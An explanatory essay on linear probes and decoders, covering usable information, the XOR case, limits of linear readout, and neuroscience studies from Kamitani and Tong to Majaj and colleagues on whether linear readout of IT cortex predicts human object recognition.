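# Linear probes as a test of whether a feature is usable: when the assumption of linear readout holds and when it misleads

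## What does a linear probe measure, and what makes a feature usable?

A linear probe is a simple statistical model fit to the internal activity of a brain or an artificial neural network to predict some property of the input, such as whether a picture shows a cat. Neuroscientists, who call it a linear decoder, have used it since the early 2000s, and machine-learning researchers began to adopt it around 2016. Linear probes are appealing partly because they are easy to fit, but mostly because their success seems to show that the system itself could use the property. If a weighted sum of the activity is enough to recover the property, then the next stage of processing, which also forms weighted sums, should be able to recover and use it too. Whether this inference is sound depends on what recovers the property and which operations it uses, so a few terms need defining first.

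### Fitting and scoring a probe

The activations, X, are a vector of numbers describing a system's response to one input, with one number for each unit in a network layer or each recorded neuron in a brain area. A feature, Y, is a property of the input that a researcher looks for in the activations, such as the part of speech of a word or the position of a bar on a screen. It is defined independently of the system. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) defines a probe as a supervised model that learns the best mapping between X and Y, subject to limits on the form of the mapping. The probe's expressivity is how wide a range of functions those limits allow.

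A linear probe has little of it. For a yes-or-no feature it takes the form

P(Y = 1 | x) = σ(w·x + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the activation vector for one input, w holds one weight per unit, c is a constant, and the logistic function σ converts w·x + c into a probability. The points where w·x + c equals zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary in activation space. The probe predicts "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. If some hyperplane puts every "yes" case on one side and every "no" case on the other, the feature is linearly separable. For a feature with several values, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, give each value its own weights and constant and pass the scores through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that add up to one.

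Training the probe changes w and c but not the network. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, stores the activations, and adjusts w and c to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. For a linear probe this problem is convex, so a poor score cannot be the result of training getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

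A probe's accuracy should be measured on data outside the training set, since a model with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels by chance. The choice of held-out data also matters. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) gives the example of a decoder that separates one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. Success on new recordings of responses to the same two photographs shows only that they evoke different responses, which they also do in the retina. Adding photographs does not solve this problem if the training and test sets share them. Only a test on new cats and dogs supports the claim that the brain area separates the two categories.

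### Present, usable and used

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, point out that Shannon's theory of communication included a receiver, and that neuroscientists tend to leave it out. Their illustration is a thermostat in which a wire carries current from a temperature gauge to a heater. One heater might run for as long as current flows; another might switch from off to on, or back, each time a current passes. The same current has different effects in the two, and no measurement of the wire alone can settle which heater is at the end of it. Brain imaging, they complain, mostly treats the experimenter as the receiver, when the receiver of interest is the rest of the cortex.

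A reader is anything that takes in the activations and acts on them, such as a neuron, a brain area, the next layer, the whole remainder of a network, or a classifier that an engineer has attached. Defining a reader separates the loose claim that a system "represents" a feature into four claims of very different strength. The feature is present if the activations depend on it statistically in any way. It is decodable if a probe of a stated kind can predict it from the activations. It is usable if a stated reader could extract it with the operations that reader can perform. It is used if it has a causal effect, through those activations, on what the system does.

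A good score on held-out data shows that a feature is decodable, and therefore present. Concluding that it is usable also requires an assumption about whatever reads the activations. Showing that the model uses it requires an experiment that changes the activations and measures the effect on the output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between the formation of a representation, which occurs between input and activations and can be examined with probes, and its use, which occurs between activations and output.

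Examples of features that are decodable but unused are easy to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, mentions information left over from earlier processing that no later computation accesses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a language model had picked the wrong one of about 50 candidates. It fitted a linear probe to the final layer's residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. In one condition, the probe recovered the right answer on 73.9 per cent of these trials, some 37 times the chance rate. After the final layer, a transformer usually applies a normalisation step and then a fixed matrix that gives each possible next token a score, which together are close to a linear readout. A linear readout with suitable weights could therefore have extracted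 the answer, but the model's own readout did not turn it into the output.

### Decoding from the retina

Suppose that a probe may be any function whatever. Its best possible score then measures presence, for which information theory has an exact quantity, the mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). H(Y) is the uncertainty, or entropy, of the feature, which comes to 1 bit for a fair yes-or-no question, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. Now let a later stage compute its activations X₂ from those of an earlier stage X₁ and from nothing else. The data processing inequality says that

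I(X₂;Y) ≤ I(X₁;Y).

This is because we can turn any predictor on X₂ into a predictor on X₁ that does exactly as well, by running the processing step on X₁ and then applying the original predictor.

An unlimited probe can therefore decode at least as much from an early stage as from a later one. Every object that a person can recognise by sight is decodable from the retina, because the rest of the visual system does that decoding. Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists use the phrase "decoding from the retina" to remind one another that this does not make the retina an organ of object recognition. In an artificial network, if each input produces a distinct activation vector at every layer, a powerful enough probe can extract the same information from any layer, so comparing layers does not show where the network does the computation.

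The inequality applies only when the later stage gets all its input through the earlier one. Kriegeskorte and Douglas observe that about a third of the possible pairs of visual areas in the primate cortex are directly connected, so a signal can skip an earlier area on its way to a later one. In a transformer, the inequality holds for a layer as a whole but can fail for a single position, because attention moves information between positions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a likely example in vision transformers that count objects. On the token that gathers the result for the whole image, a linear probe for the count reached about 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, plausibly because attention had moved the count there from the image patches.

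Limiting the probe restores the contrast between stages. *High accuracy decoding of dynamical motion from a large retinal population* (2014) found that a linear decoder could follow the position of a moving object from retinal activity. It also cites an earlier result that object identity could be decoded linearly from the inferior temporal cortex, late in the visual pathway, but not from the primary visual cortex, V1. In the linear sense, then, position is already explicit in the retina, while identity becomes explicit only much later. The paper notes that its analysis does not establish that the brain uses a linear decoder. Alain and Bengio found a similar progression in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. The error of a linear probe for the category fell almost without interruption, from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the last.

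Restricting a probe to linear functions does not always limit it enough. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) fitted a logistic probe to all 4,096 dimensions of the activations in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, to distinguish kinds of task. The probe performed at ceiling at every depth, so its results could not be used to locate the relevant processing in the network.

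### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit inside the definition of information. Let V be the family of functions that a predictor may choose from. Each function f in V takes in an activation vector and returns a probability for every value of the feature. The remaining uncertainty is then

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V can reach,

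and H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors in V that receive no activations and can only guess from base rates. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

For a yes-or-no feature whose two values are equally likely, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the best probe in the family always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, its loss is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and the activations hold 0.85 bits of usable information for that family. V must let the predictor ignore its input, which a linear probe can do by setting all its weights to zero. This condition keeps I_V from falling below zero. I_V equals Shannon's mutual information when V contains every function, and measures linearly usable information when V contains only linear predictors. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) note in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*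 that an activation vector may have high mutual information with a feature but little linearly usable information about it if it holds the feature in a strongly nonlinear form.

In practice, researchers train one model with the activations and one without, then take the difference between their losses on held-out data, as *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) describes. This difference is an estimate, since training doesn't find the best member of V, and a badly trained probe tends to make it too low.

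Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The ciphertext and the plain text have the same mutual information with anything one might want to know, since unlimited computation can turn one into the other. But for a family V of ordinary language models, the ciphertext has almost no usable information and the plain text has a lot. The data processing inequality fails here because its proof builds a predictor for the early stage by running the processing and then applying the later stage's predictor. If V contains language models but no decryption, that combined function is outside V, and the early stage can no longer match the later one in usable information.

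Even random processing can make a feature easier for a linear probe to read. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network for handwritten digits before it had any training. Its random layers lowered the error of a linear probe from 8 to 2 per cent, and most of the gain came at the first ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

### A worked case: two bits and their difference

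Suppose two units each hold one of two independent fair bits, a and b, so that X = (a, b). The feature Y is whether a differs from b, which is their exclusive or (XOR). X determines Y, so the mutual information between X and Y is the full 1 bit.

A linear probe with score s(a,b) = w₁a + w₂b + c cannot compute the XOR of two bits a and b. To get all four cases right, s(0,0) and s(1,1) would have to be negative, and s(0,1) and s(1,0) positive. The sum of the first two scores would then be negative and the sum of the last two positive, which is impossible because both sums equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c for any weights. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, for example with the rule a + b > 1/2, which fails only when both bits are 1.

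Measured in bits, logistic regression does worse than this suggests. Its loss is log₂(1 + e^s) on a "no" case and log₂(1 + e^(−s)) on a "yes" case. Let g(z) = log₂(1 + e^z). The average loss is the average of g over the four numbers s(0,0), s(1,1), −s(0,1) and −s(1,0), which add up to zero. Because g is convex, that average is at least g(0), which is 1 bit. Setting all the weights to zero achieves this minimum, so H_V(Y|X) = H_V(Y) = 1 bit and the probe gains 0 bits.

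A linear probe can get 75 per cent of cases right and still gain 0 bits, because the logistic form ties confidence to distance from the boundary. Any gain from being confident on three cases is cancelled by the loss on the fourth. A reader that applied the threshold first, and then learned how reliable each answer was, would do better. Its "no" would always be correct and its "yes" would be correct two times in three, which leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.31 bits. A full description of a linear probe family must therefore include what happens after the sum.

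Now give the reader two ReLU units, where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0.

| a | b | a differs from b | ReLU(a+b) | ReLU(a+b−1) | ReLU(a+b) − 2·ReLU(a+b−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the feature. Applying a steep logistic function to it brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the same two activations hold 1 bit of usable information for this reader.

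One can also treat the two ReLU outputs as the next layer's activations and fit a linear probe to them. This probe gains 1 bit, while the linear probe one layer earlier gained none. The mutual information with the feature is 1 bit at both layers. The information about the pair of bits falls from 2 bits to 1.5, because (0,1) and (1,0) now produce the same activations.

### When a linear score is a lower bound

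The example suggests a rule that many researchers rely on, that a linear probe can only underestimate how well a feature can be read out. *Bridging Conflicting Views on Eye Position Signals*, a modelling study of eye movements, describes its linear decoder as setting a lower bound on decodability. The rule always holds for decodability if that means prediction by any decoder, but whether it holds for usability depends on the system that reads the feature.

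Let V be the probe's family of functions and U the reader's. If every function in V is also in U, the best function in U does at least as well as the best in V, so H_U(Y|X) ≤ H_V(Y|X). Xu and colleagues prove this inequality. Extending it to usable information also requires H_U(Y) = H_V(Y), meaning that both families predict the feature equally well without the activations. This holds for a feature with a fixed set of values, because any model with free constants can match the base rates. It may fail for a continuous feature, because each family includes assumptions about the spread of the errors, so comparing the losses directly is safer.

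A reader with ReLU units and access to every activation meets the condition, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), so a pair of units can pass on any weighted sum z unchanged. A high linear probe score is therefore good evidence that such a reader can use the feature, but a low score is nearly uninformative. For XOR, the probe gives a lower bound of 0 bits on the usable information, while the true value is 1 bit.

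The condition breaks when the reader lacks something that the probe has. The plainest thing to lack is inputs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas are careful on this point: linear decodability indicates what a downstream neuron could read if it received input from a "sufficient portion" of the pattern. The portion can matter enormously. Suppose that 10,000 units each carry a yes-or-no feature very weakly, with average responses to "yes" and "no" that differ by 0.05 standard deviations, and that their noise is normal and independent. A linear probe on all of them is right 99.4 per cent of the time. A linear reader with 100 of them is right 60 per cent of the time. It makes no difference whether this reader has only 100 inputs or has all 10,000 and can give weight to no more than 100. (Noise in real neurons is often correlated, which would change the figures.)

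Low rank is a less obvious limit on what a component can read. An attention head in a transformer reads the residual stream through matrices that typically keep only 128 of its 4,096 dimensions. If a feature changes the activations only along the other 3,968, a probe on the full stream can score perfectly while the head gets no information about the feature. This limit wouldn't matter for a single yes-or-no feature if the matrices could change, because the feature would need only one dimension. But the matrices in a trained network are fixed, and even adjustable ones would lose information about a feature that needs more independent directions than the head has dimensions.

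A reader can be more flexible than the probe in one respect and more restricted in another. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) think this is likely in the brain, where readout is probably both nonlinear and sparse. They conclude that a linear model which pools every recorded neuron may be both "overly limiting" and "overly greedy". In that case, neither the probe's family of functions nor the reader's contains the other, so the linear score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the reader's performance. Limiting the linear probe to as many units as the reader can use would put it back inside the reader's family and restore the lower bound, provided that the recording resolves individual units. Functional MRI does not, since a single measurement point in V1 pools about 40,000 neurons, according to a figure cited by de-Wit and colleagues.

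## Why did neuroscientists restrict decoders to linear functions?

Neuroscientists preferred linear decoders for several reasons. Only one, that a single downstream neuron could compute the same function as the decoder, concerns what the brain can use. The others concern statistics and interpretation, and would apply even if no neuron formed weighted sums.

### Early decoding studies

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and researchers traditionally analysed each voxel separately. In *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) "brain reading"*, Cox and Savoy (2003) instead trained classifiers, including linear discriminant analysis, on the pattern across many voxels while people looked at pictures of objects. The classifiers could distinguish ten kinds of object from 20 seconds of data, and worked equally well on scans from another session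 more than a week later. Cox and Savoy emphasised the method's sensitivity, since the pattern held far more information than researchers had been getting from single voxels.

Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, applied the same idea to a feature that seemed too fine for the scanner to resolve. V1 cells that prefer the same orientation cluster in columns, which in monkeys are 0.3 to 0.5 mm wide. The voxels were 3 mm wide, so each should respond almost equally to every orientation. Kamitani and Tong expected slight biases to remain, and combined them across 400 voxels in V1 and its neighbour V2. Four people viewed striped gratings at eight orientations. For each orientation, the decoder computed a weighted sum of the voxel responses, then chose the orientation with the largest sum. Its root-mean-square error ranged from 17.9 to 31.2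 degrees across the four people, compared with 52.8 degrees for guessing.

A control experiment shows why the linear restriction mattered. The stripes shifted at random from flash to flash, so each pixel was bright equally often at every orientation. Any weighted sum of pixels therefore had the same average for every orientation, and no threshold could cleanly separate them. Linear decoders failed on the pixels but succeeded after Kamitani and Tong passed the images through oriented filters with a threshold, a rough model of V1. Because the decoder couldn't compute orientation from the pixels itself, its success on the voxels had to depend on processing in the brain. A more flexible decoder could have computed orientation from the pixels, so its success on the voxels would have been much weaker evidence of that processing.

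This is a good reason to use a linear decoder on brain scans, but it doesn't show that the brain can use the decoded feature, because no neuron takes voxels as inputs. Recordings from neurons come closer to what a downstream cell might receive. In *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005) recorded at more than 300 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two monkeys while showing them 77 greyscale pictures in eight categories, such as toys, human faces and vehicles. Each picture appeared at least ten times, for 93 milliseconds each time, and the monkeys' only task was to keep their eyes on a central point.

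For each presentation of a picture, the decoder received spike counts from 256 sites in four 50-millisecond bins, 1,024 numbers in all, starting 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Hung and colleagues had recorded the sites at different times and combined them as if they were independent. They trained one linear classifier per category on 70 per cent of the presentations of each picture, and the decoder's answer was the category whose classifier had the highest output. On the remaining presentations, the decoder gave the right category 94 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent by chance. A similar decoder identified the exact picture 72 per cent of the time, against 1.3 per cent by chance.

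The training and test sets behind the 94 per cent figure contained the same pictures, as in the earlier example of the cat and the dog, so other results from the study are better evidence that IT separates the categories. Accuracy was only slightly lower on pictures left out of the training set, and it fell by less than 10 per cent when the test pictures differed in size or position from the training pictures. It fell substantially when Hung and colleagues regrouped the objects at random. However, they did not equalise brightness or contrast, and they acknowledge that such simple properties partly reveal the category.

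### The linear-readout argument

Hung and colleagues tried several classifiers and chose a linear one for the main analysis because the cortex could easily implement it as "a thresholded sum of weighted synaptic inputs". The argument behind this choice takes only a few steps. Suppose that a model neuron receives activations x through synapses with strengths w and has a threshold θ. It fires when

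w·x > θ, or equivalently w·x − θ > 0.

This is the linear probe's decision rule with c = −θ, so the boundary between firing and silence is a hyperplane. If a decoder finds a hyperplane that separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases, a neuron with the same inputs and weights could report the feature in a single step, by firing for "yes" and staying silent for "no". *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) describes the hyperplane as a higher-order neuron that "looks down" on the population.

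The conclusion depends on three assumptions: that the neuron receives enough of the activations, that its synapses can take the required strengths, and that it adds its inputs linearly. Even if all three hold, it follows only that such a neuron could exist. Hung and colleagues say that their results do not imply that the brain decodes IT activity as they did. They suggest that cells in the prefrontal cortex could read the category from about 100 IT neurons, perhaps with synaptic weights that change with the task. Testing whether the brain does this requires behavioural experiments. Physiologists also have objections to the model neuron itself.

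The argument also applies to only part of the decoder in these studies. A single threshold neuron can distinguish faces from non-faces, but choosing among eight categories requires eight such neurons and a further step that compares their outputs. That comparison is simple, and competition between neurons might carry it out.

### Untangling

DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, explain why linear decoding works on inferior temporal cortex (IT) and fails on the retina. They treat each image as a point in a space with one axis for each of the roughly one million cells that carry signals out of the eye. A slight turn of a face moves the point slightly, so all the images that one face can produce, across changes in position, size, angle and lighting, form a continuous curved surface called an object manifold. If only the left-right and up-down angles vary, the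 manifold is a two-dimensional sheet. To recognise Joe, the brain has to separate Joe's manifold from Sam's and from those of all other objects.

No hyperplane can separate the manifolds of two faces on the retina. Each retinal cell responds to light in one small region, so moving a face activates different cells, and the face's manifold curves sharply through the space. DiCarlo and Cox compare the two manifolds to two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets don't cross, except in ambiguous cases such as heavy occlusion, so the retina has enough information to tell the faces apart, but that information is "badly formatted".

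A linear function can fail to distinguish two objects even with only four light-sensitive cells, arranged in a ring. Suppose object A lights two neighbouring cells and object B lights two opposite cells, at any position on the ring. Each cell is then lit in half the views of each object. A weighted sum of the cells therefore has the same average for both objects, (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)/2, so no threshold can separate all the views of A from all the views of B.

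We can add a layer with one detector for each pair of neighbours. The detector for cells 1 and 2 computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both cells are lit and 0 otherwise.

| Object | Cells 1 to 4 | Detector that responds | Sum of the four detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 0 | cells 1 and 2 | 1 |
| A | 0 1 1 0 | cells 2 and 3 | 1 |
| A | 0 0 1 1 | cells 3 and 4 | 1 |
| A | 1 0 0 1 | cells 4 and 1 | 1 |
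| B | 1 0 1 0 | none | 0 |
| B | 0 1 0 1 | none | 0 |

A neuron that adds the detectors' outputs with equal weights and has a threshold of 1/2 can tell A from B at every position. Complex cells in the visual cortex are thought to tolerate some change in position in a similar way, by pooling over simpler cells. DiCarlo and Cox wrote in 2007 that nobody knew how the visual pathway as a whole untangles objects. Among other things, they suggested that it first spreads the signals over a much larger population, since V1 has about 100 times as many neurons as the retina has output cells. This leaves more room for a hyperplane to pass between the manifolds.

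The ring also illustrates their distinction between flattening a manifold and collapsing it. The detectors preserve the position of A, since a different one responds at each position, but lose the position of B, because both views of B produce four zeros. DiCarlo and Cox argue that a good representation flattens each manifold into a smooth sheet, keeps the sheets apart and lines them up. One hyperplane can then separate Joe from Sam, and another can separate left from right for both. This would explain why IT neurons respond over only a limited range of positions, which would be a defect if their function were to discard position. Hung and colleagues could decode approximate position and size from the same IT population they used to decode category.

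DiCarlo and Cox illustrate untangling with simulated neurons. They computed the V1 responses from images, but had to assume the tuning of the IT cells because nobody knew how to do the same for IT. Their pictures therefore show what untangled manifolds would look like, and the evidence that IT has them comes from decoding. Linear classifiers that worked on about 200 IT neurons failed on a simulated V1 population of the same size. By 2012, DiCarlo and colleagues could cite several studies in which objects were easier to identify from the activity of IT populations than from that of populations at earlier stages.

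### What makes information "explicit"

One could also describe object recognition as a single, very complicated decision applied to the retina's output. DiCarlo and Cox concede that this description differs from theirs largely in terminology. They prefer to describe recognition as a series of new representations followed by a simple decision, because this fits the stages of the visual pathway and a single neuron could make that decision. They therefore draw the line between representation and readout according to what a single neuron can do.

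The word "explicit" marks that distinction. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use it for information that downstream neurons can read directly, and trace the term to a 2011 paper by Kriegeskorte, among other work. DiCarlo and colleagues use it for information available to a simple weighted sum. In the ring example, the object's identity is implicit in the four cells and explicit in the four detectors.

These two definitions agree only if a weighted sum followed by a threshold is all that a neuron can compute. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that single neurons could also perform simple nonlinear readout, such as a radial basis function. A common form is

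r(x) = exp(−‖x − m‖² / 2s²),

where m is the neuron's preferred pattern of activations and s sets how quickly its response falls as x moves away from m in any direction. The patterns that push this response above a threshold form a ball around m, whereas a linear neuron responds to everything on one side of a hyperplane. Suppose that an activation can be −1, 0 or 1 and the feature is whether it equals 0. No linear neuron can separate the middle value from both its neighbours, but a radial basis neuron with m = 0 can. If the brain contains such neurons, some information that linear decoders miss is still explicit in the sense of being directly readable.

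Hung and colleagues tested a nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. With more than 64 sites, the more complex classifiers were no better than linear ones. This is only weak support for the linear description of IT, because the training set was small. They showed 77 pictures ten times each and held back 30 per cent of the presentations, which left about 540 training examples for up to 1,024 inputs. With so few examples, it would have been hard for a flexible classifier to outperform a linear one, even if IT contained nonlinear information that it could use.

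### Reasons that do not concern usability

Shortage of data is itself a reason to use linear models. Kamitani and Tong had at most 192 trials per person for their 400 voxels. A quadratic decoder, which also uses the square of each voxel and the product of each pair, would have needed another 80,200 weights for every orientation. *Comparison of multivariate classifiers and response normalizations for pattern-information fMRI* tested six classifiers on about an hour of scanning per person and concluded that linear decoders may perform best under those conditions. Kragel, Carter and Huettel (2012) searched the literature up to August 2011 and found that recent growth had been in linear rather than nonlinear classifiers. A decoder that performs best because it needs fewer examples may be the right choice for a small experiment, but its performance is not evidence of how neurons read one another,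 because the brain may have had years to learn its own readout.

Researchers also use linear models to compare sets of features fairly, for example to test whether phonetic or syntactic features better predict a brain area's response to speech. They usually do this with an encoding model, which predicts activations from features, the reverse of a decoder. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the comparison is uninformative if the model can compute any function and one set of features determines the other. The model could then compute the second set from the first, so the first would always predict at least as well. A linear encoding model avoids this because a set predicts well only if the activations are roughly a weighted sum of its features.

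The linear-readout argument cannot justify restricting encoding models to linear functions of their features. An encoding model of V1 that starts from image features represents all the processing between the eye and V1, which is nonlinear. Its weights do not correspond to the synapses of a cell that receives input from V1. The restriction expresses a hypothesis about which features V1 represents, and it can be useful for that purpose regardless of how the next area uses them.

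Linear models are also attractive because they assign one weight to each voxel or neuron. Kamitani and Tong used these weights to map the orientation that each voxel favoured. But the weights are a weaker reason to use linear models than they seem, because they are easy to misread, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn. Suppose voxel 1 contains a signal plus noise, and voxel 2 contains only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts voxel 2 from voxel 1, which cancels the noise and leaves the signal. Voxel 2 therefore gets as large a weight as voxel 1, although it holds no information about the feature by itself.

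The statistical and usability arguments for linear decoders are independent. With unlimited data, the statistical argument would disappear but the usability argument would still hold. If physiologists showed that the next brain area reads out its input nonlinearly, the usability argument would weaken, though a small dataset would still favour a linear decoder. Researchers who cite "standard practice" for a linear probe leave it unclear which argument they are relying on.

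### From brains to artificial networks

Alain and Bengio were one of several groups that brought probing from neuroscience to artificial networks. They chose linear probes because these have the same form as the last layer of a typical image classifier, which computes softmax(Wh + b) from the activations h of the layer before. Training directly pushes the network to make the classes linearly separable in h, because the last layer cannot separate them otherwise. Any linear separability in earlier layers is a by-product, so Alain and Bengio were surprised that it rose so steadily with depth.

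They illustrate the importance of format by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hex dump, a printout of an image file as rows of digits and letters. The hex dump contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person spot the lion in time to escape. Their point is similar to DiCarlo and Cox's about the retina, except that the last layer of the network takes the place of a downstream neuron.

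The argument for linear decoders is stronger for the activations just before a network's last layer than it is in the brain, because the last layer is known to receive all of those activations and compute weighted sums of them. But this holds only for that layer and for the classes the network was trained to predict. Earlier activations feed into another layer, with many more after it. A linear probe there measures how close the classes already are to the format that the last layer needs, which may differ from what the next layer can extract.

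A probe's error also depends on how much of the layer it receives. Alain and Bengio kept their ResNet-50 probes small by pooling each channel over the whole image, which left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. Error may have fallen with depth partly because later probes received more inputs. That can't explain the whole drop, because error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six blocks that each had 1,024 channels.

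Alain and Bengio suggest that researchers could use the same probes with other labels, to test whether a part of the model contains "any information" about some factor. Their reason for using linear probes does not apply here. A network trained to name objects has no final layer that reads out a lamp's position, so the form of its last layer does not show how it would use that feature. Also, a low score from a linear probe cannot show that the information is absent.

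## Has linear readout been shown to predict behaviour?

A successful linear decoder shows that a suitable neuron could read a feature from a weighted sum of neural activity, but not that the brain reads it that way. Researchers can test whether it does by comparing the decoder's mistakes with people's. If the decoder succeeds and fails on the same tests as people, that is evidence that their recognition depends on something like that weighted sum.

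### Linking hypotheses

In *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates …*, Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) made the fullest comparison of this kind. They call a rule that converts neural activity into a choice a linking hypothesis. It specifies which brain area to use, how many neurons, over what period, and whether the timing of spikes counts or only their number. It also specifies the decoder and how it learns its weights. Once all of this is fixed, the rule predicts how accurate a subject will be on any recognition test, so the subject's actual accuracy can contradict it.

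Majaj and colleagues made 5,760 images from 3D models of 64 objects, eight in each of eight categories such as boats, cars and faces. They placed each object on a random natural background, which on average gave no information about the object's identity. At the lowest of three levels of variation, each object always appeared in the centre and in the same view. At the highest level, they also varied its position and size and rotated it by up to 90 degrees around each axis.

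In all, 104 people took part online. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, after which the person chose one of eight pictures, showing either eight categories, eight cars or eight faces. Each eight-way choice contains eight yes-or-no tests, such as car or not car, so the three sets and three levels of variation gave 72 tests. Majaj and colleagues dropped the eight face tests at the highest level, where people did no better than guessing, which left 64. They scored each test by

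d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate),

where Z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means guessing, 2 corresponds to 84.1 per cent correct on a two-way choice, and 5 to 99.4 per cent. The average d′ was 3.46 for categories, 1.49 for cars and 0.50 for faces.

The neural data came from two monkeys that saw the same images but only had to keep their eyes on a central point. Electrode arrays recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, an area between V1 and IT. Most sites picked up activity from several neurons. Each image appeared at least 28 times, and usually about 50. Majaj and colleagues did not record from V1, so they simulated it with a bank of filters that detect oriented edges.

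Their main linking hypothesis used each IT site's mean firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after an image appeared, averaged over all its presentations. They trained the same kind of decoder as Hung and colleagues, with one linear classifier per option, on some of the images and tested it on the rest, which gave a predicted d′ for each of the 64 tests. The classifiers learned from the correct labels, not from people's answers, so training did not fit them to the human pattern of mistakes.

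### How the rules fared

Majaj and colleagues measured how closely each linking hypothesis matched human performance by its consistency, the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and human d′ across the 64 tests. Consistency is 1 if the hypothesis ranks the tests by difficulty in the same order as people do, even if it is less accurate on every test. The median consistency between an individual and the whole group was 0.929, with a 68 per cent interval from 0.882 to 0.957. A hypothesis passed if its consistency fell within that interval, which would make it indistinguishable from another person on this measure.

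They tested 944 linking hypotheses, varying the number of units in each. The main comparisons came out as follows.

| Input to the linear decoder | Result |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Below the human range |
| Simulated V1 | Below the human range |
| V4 firing rates | Below the human range |
| Mean firing rates at about 100 or more IT sites | Within the human range |
| The same IT activity in windows as short as 10 milliseconds | No measurable change |
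| IT activity with the correlations between sites on single trials preserved | No measurable change |
| Face-selective IT sites for face tests, other IT sites for the rest | No improvement |

V4 neurons respond to smaller parts of the image than IT neurons do, so V4 might have failed partly because the recorded neurons did not respond to objects away from the centre. Majaj and colleagues therefore ran 32 tests in which the object stayed in the centre. On these tests, the IT rule had a consistency of 0.868, close to the human figure of 0.887. The V4 rule had a consistency of −0.196, so its order of difficulty was, if anything, slightly the reverse of people's.

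The results for finer IT codes show only that spike timing and correlated firing were not needed to predict these 64 scores. Majaj and colleagues say they do not rule out either. Because predictions had already reached the human range, a better code had little room to show an advantage.

The decoder needed about 100 sites to match people's order of difficulty, but it would need many more neurons to match their accuracy. Majaj and colleagues extrapolated that 529 sites would be enough if the decoder could average each site's responses over repeated presentations. People saw each image only once, and the decoder needed about 60 sites on single presentations to match one averaged site. It also needed about two single neurons to match a site that recorded several. Multiplying 529 by 60 and by 2 gives roughly 60,000 neurons, less than 1 per cent of the 10 million or so thought to send signals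 out of IT. This estimate assumes about 40 training images per object and could change if noise is correlated across neurons.

### Why the pattern of mistakes matters more than accuracy

High decoding accuracy is weak evidence about the brain's readout because it depends heavily on the number of neurons. Majaj and colleagues estimated that about 22,000 averaged V4 sites would match the typical human d′. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy could therefore conclude that a large enough V4 population explains recognition as well as IT does.

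The pattern of accuracy across tests differs between V4 and IT. V4 decoders did better than people on some tests with little variation, and worse on tests with a lot. This makes sense if V4 activity stays close to the image, since such a decoder can easily recognise a car that always appears in the same view. Adding V4 neurons can't fix this mismatch with people, because it would make the decoder even better on tests where it already beats them. Adding IT neurons raised accuracy but didn't change the relationship between easy and difficult tests.

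Consistency is a coarse measure. The three sets of tests differ greatly in average difficulty, and a rule can raise its consistency a lot by capturing only that difference. Suppose people found every category test easier than every car test, and every car test easier than every face test. A rule that ranked the three sets correctly but gave every test within a set the same score would then have a consistency of 0.94. The real sets probably overlap, which would lower this figure, and the failure of V4 shows that a decoder does not automatically rank the sets correctly. But a high consistency does not mean that the decoder and a person misclassify the same images. Majaj and colleagues suggest the pattern of confusions on individual images as a natural next test.

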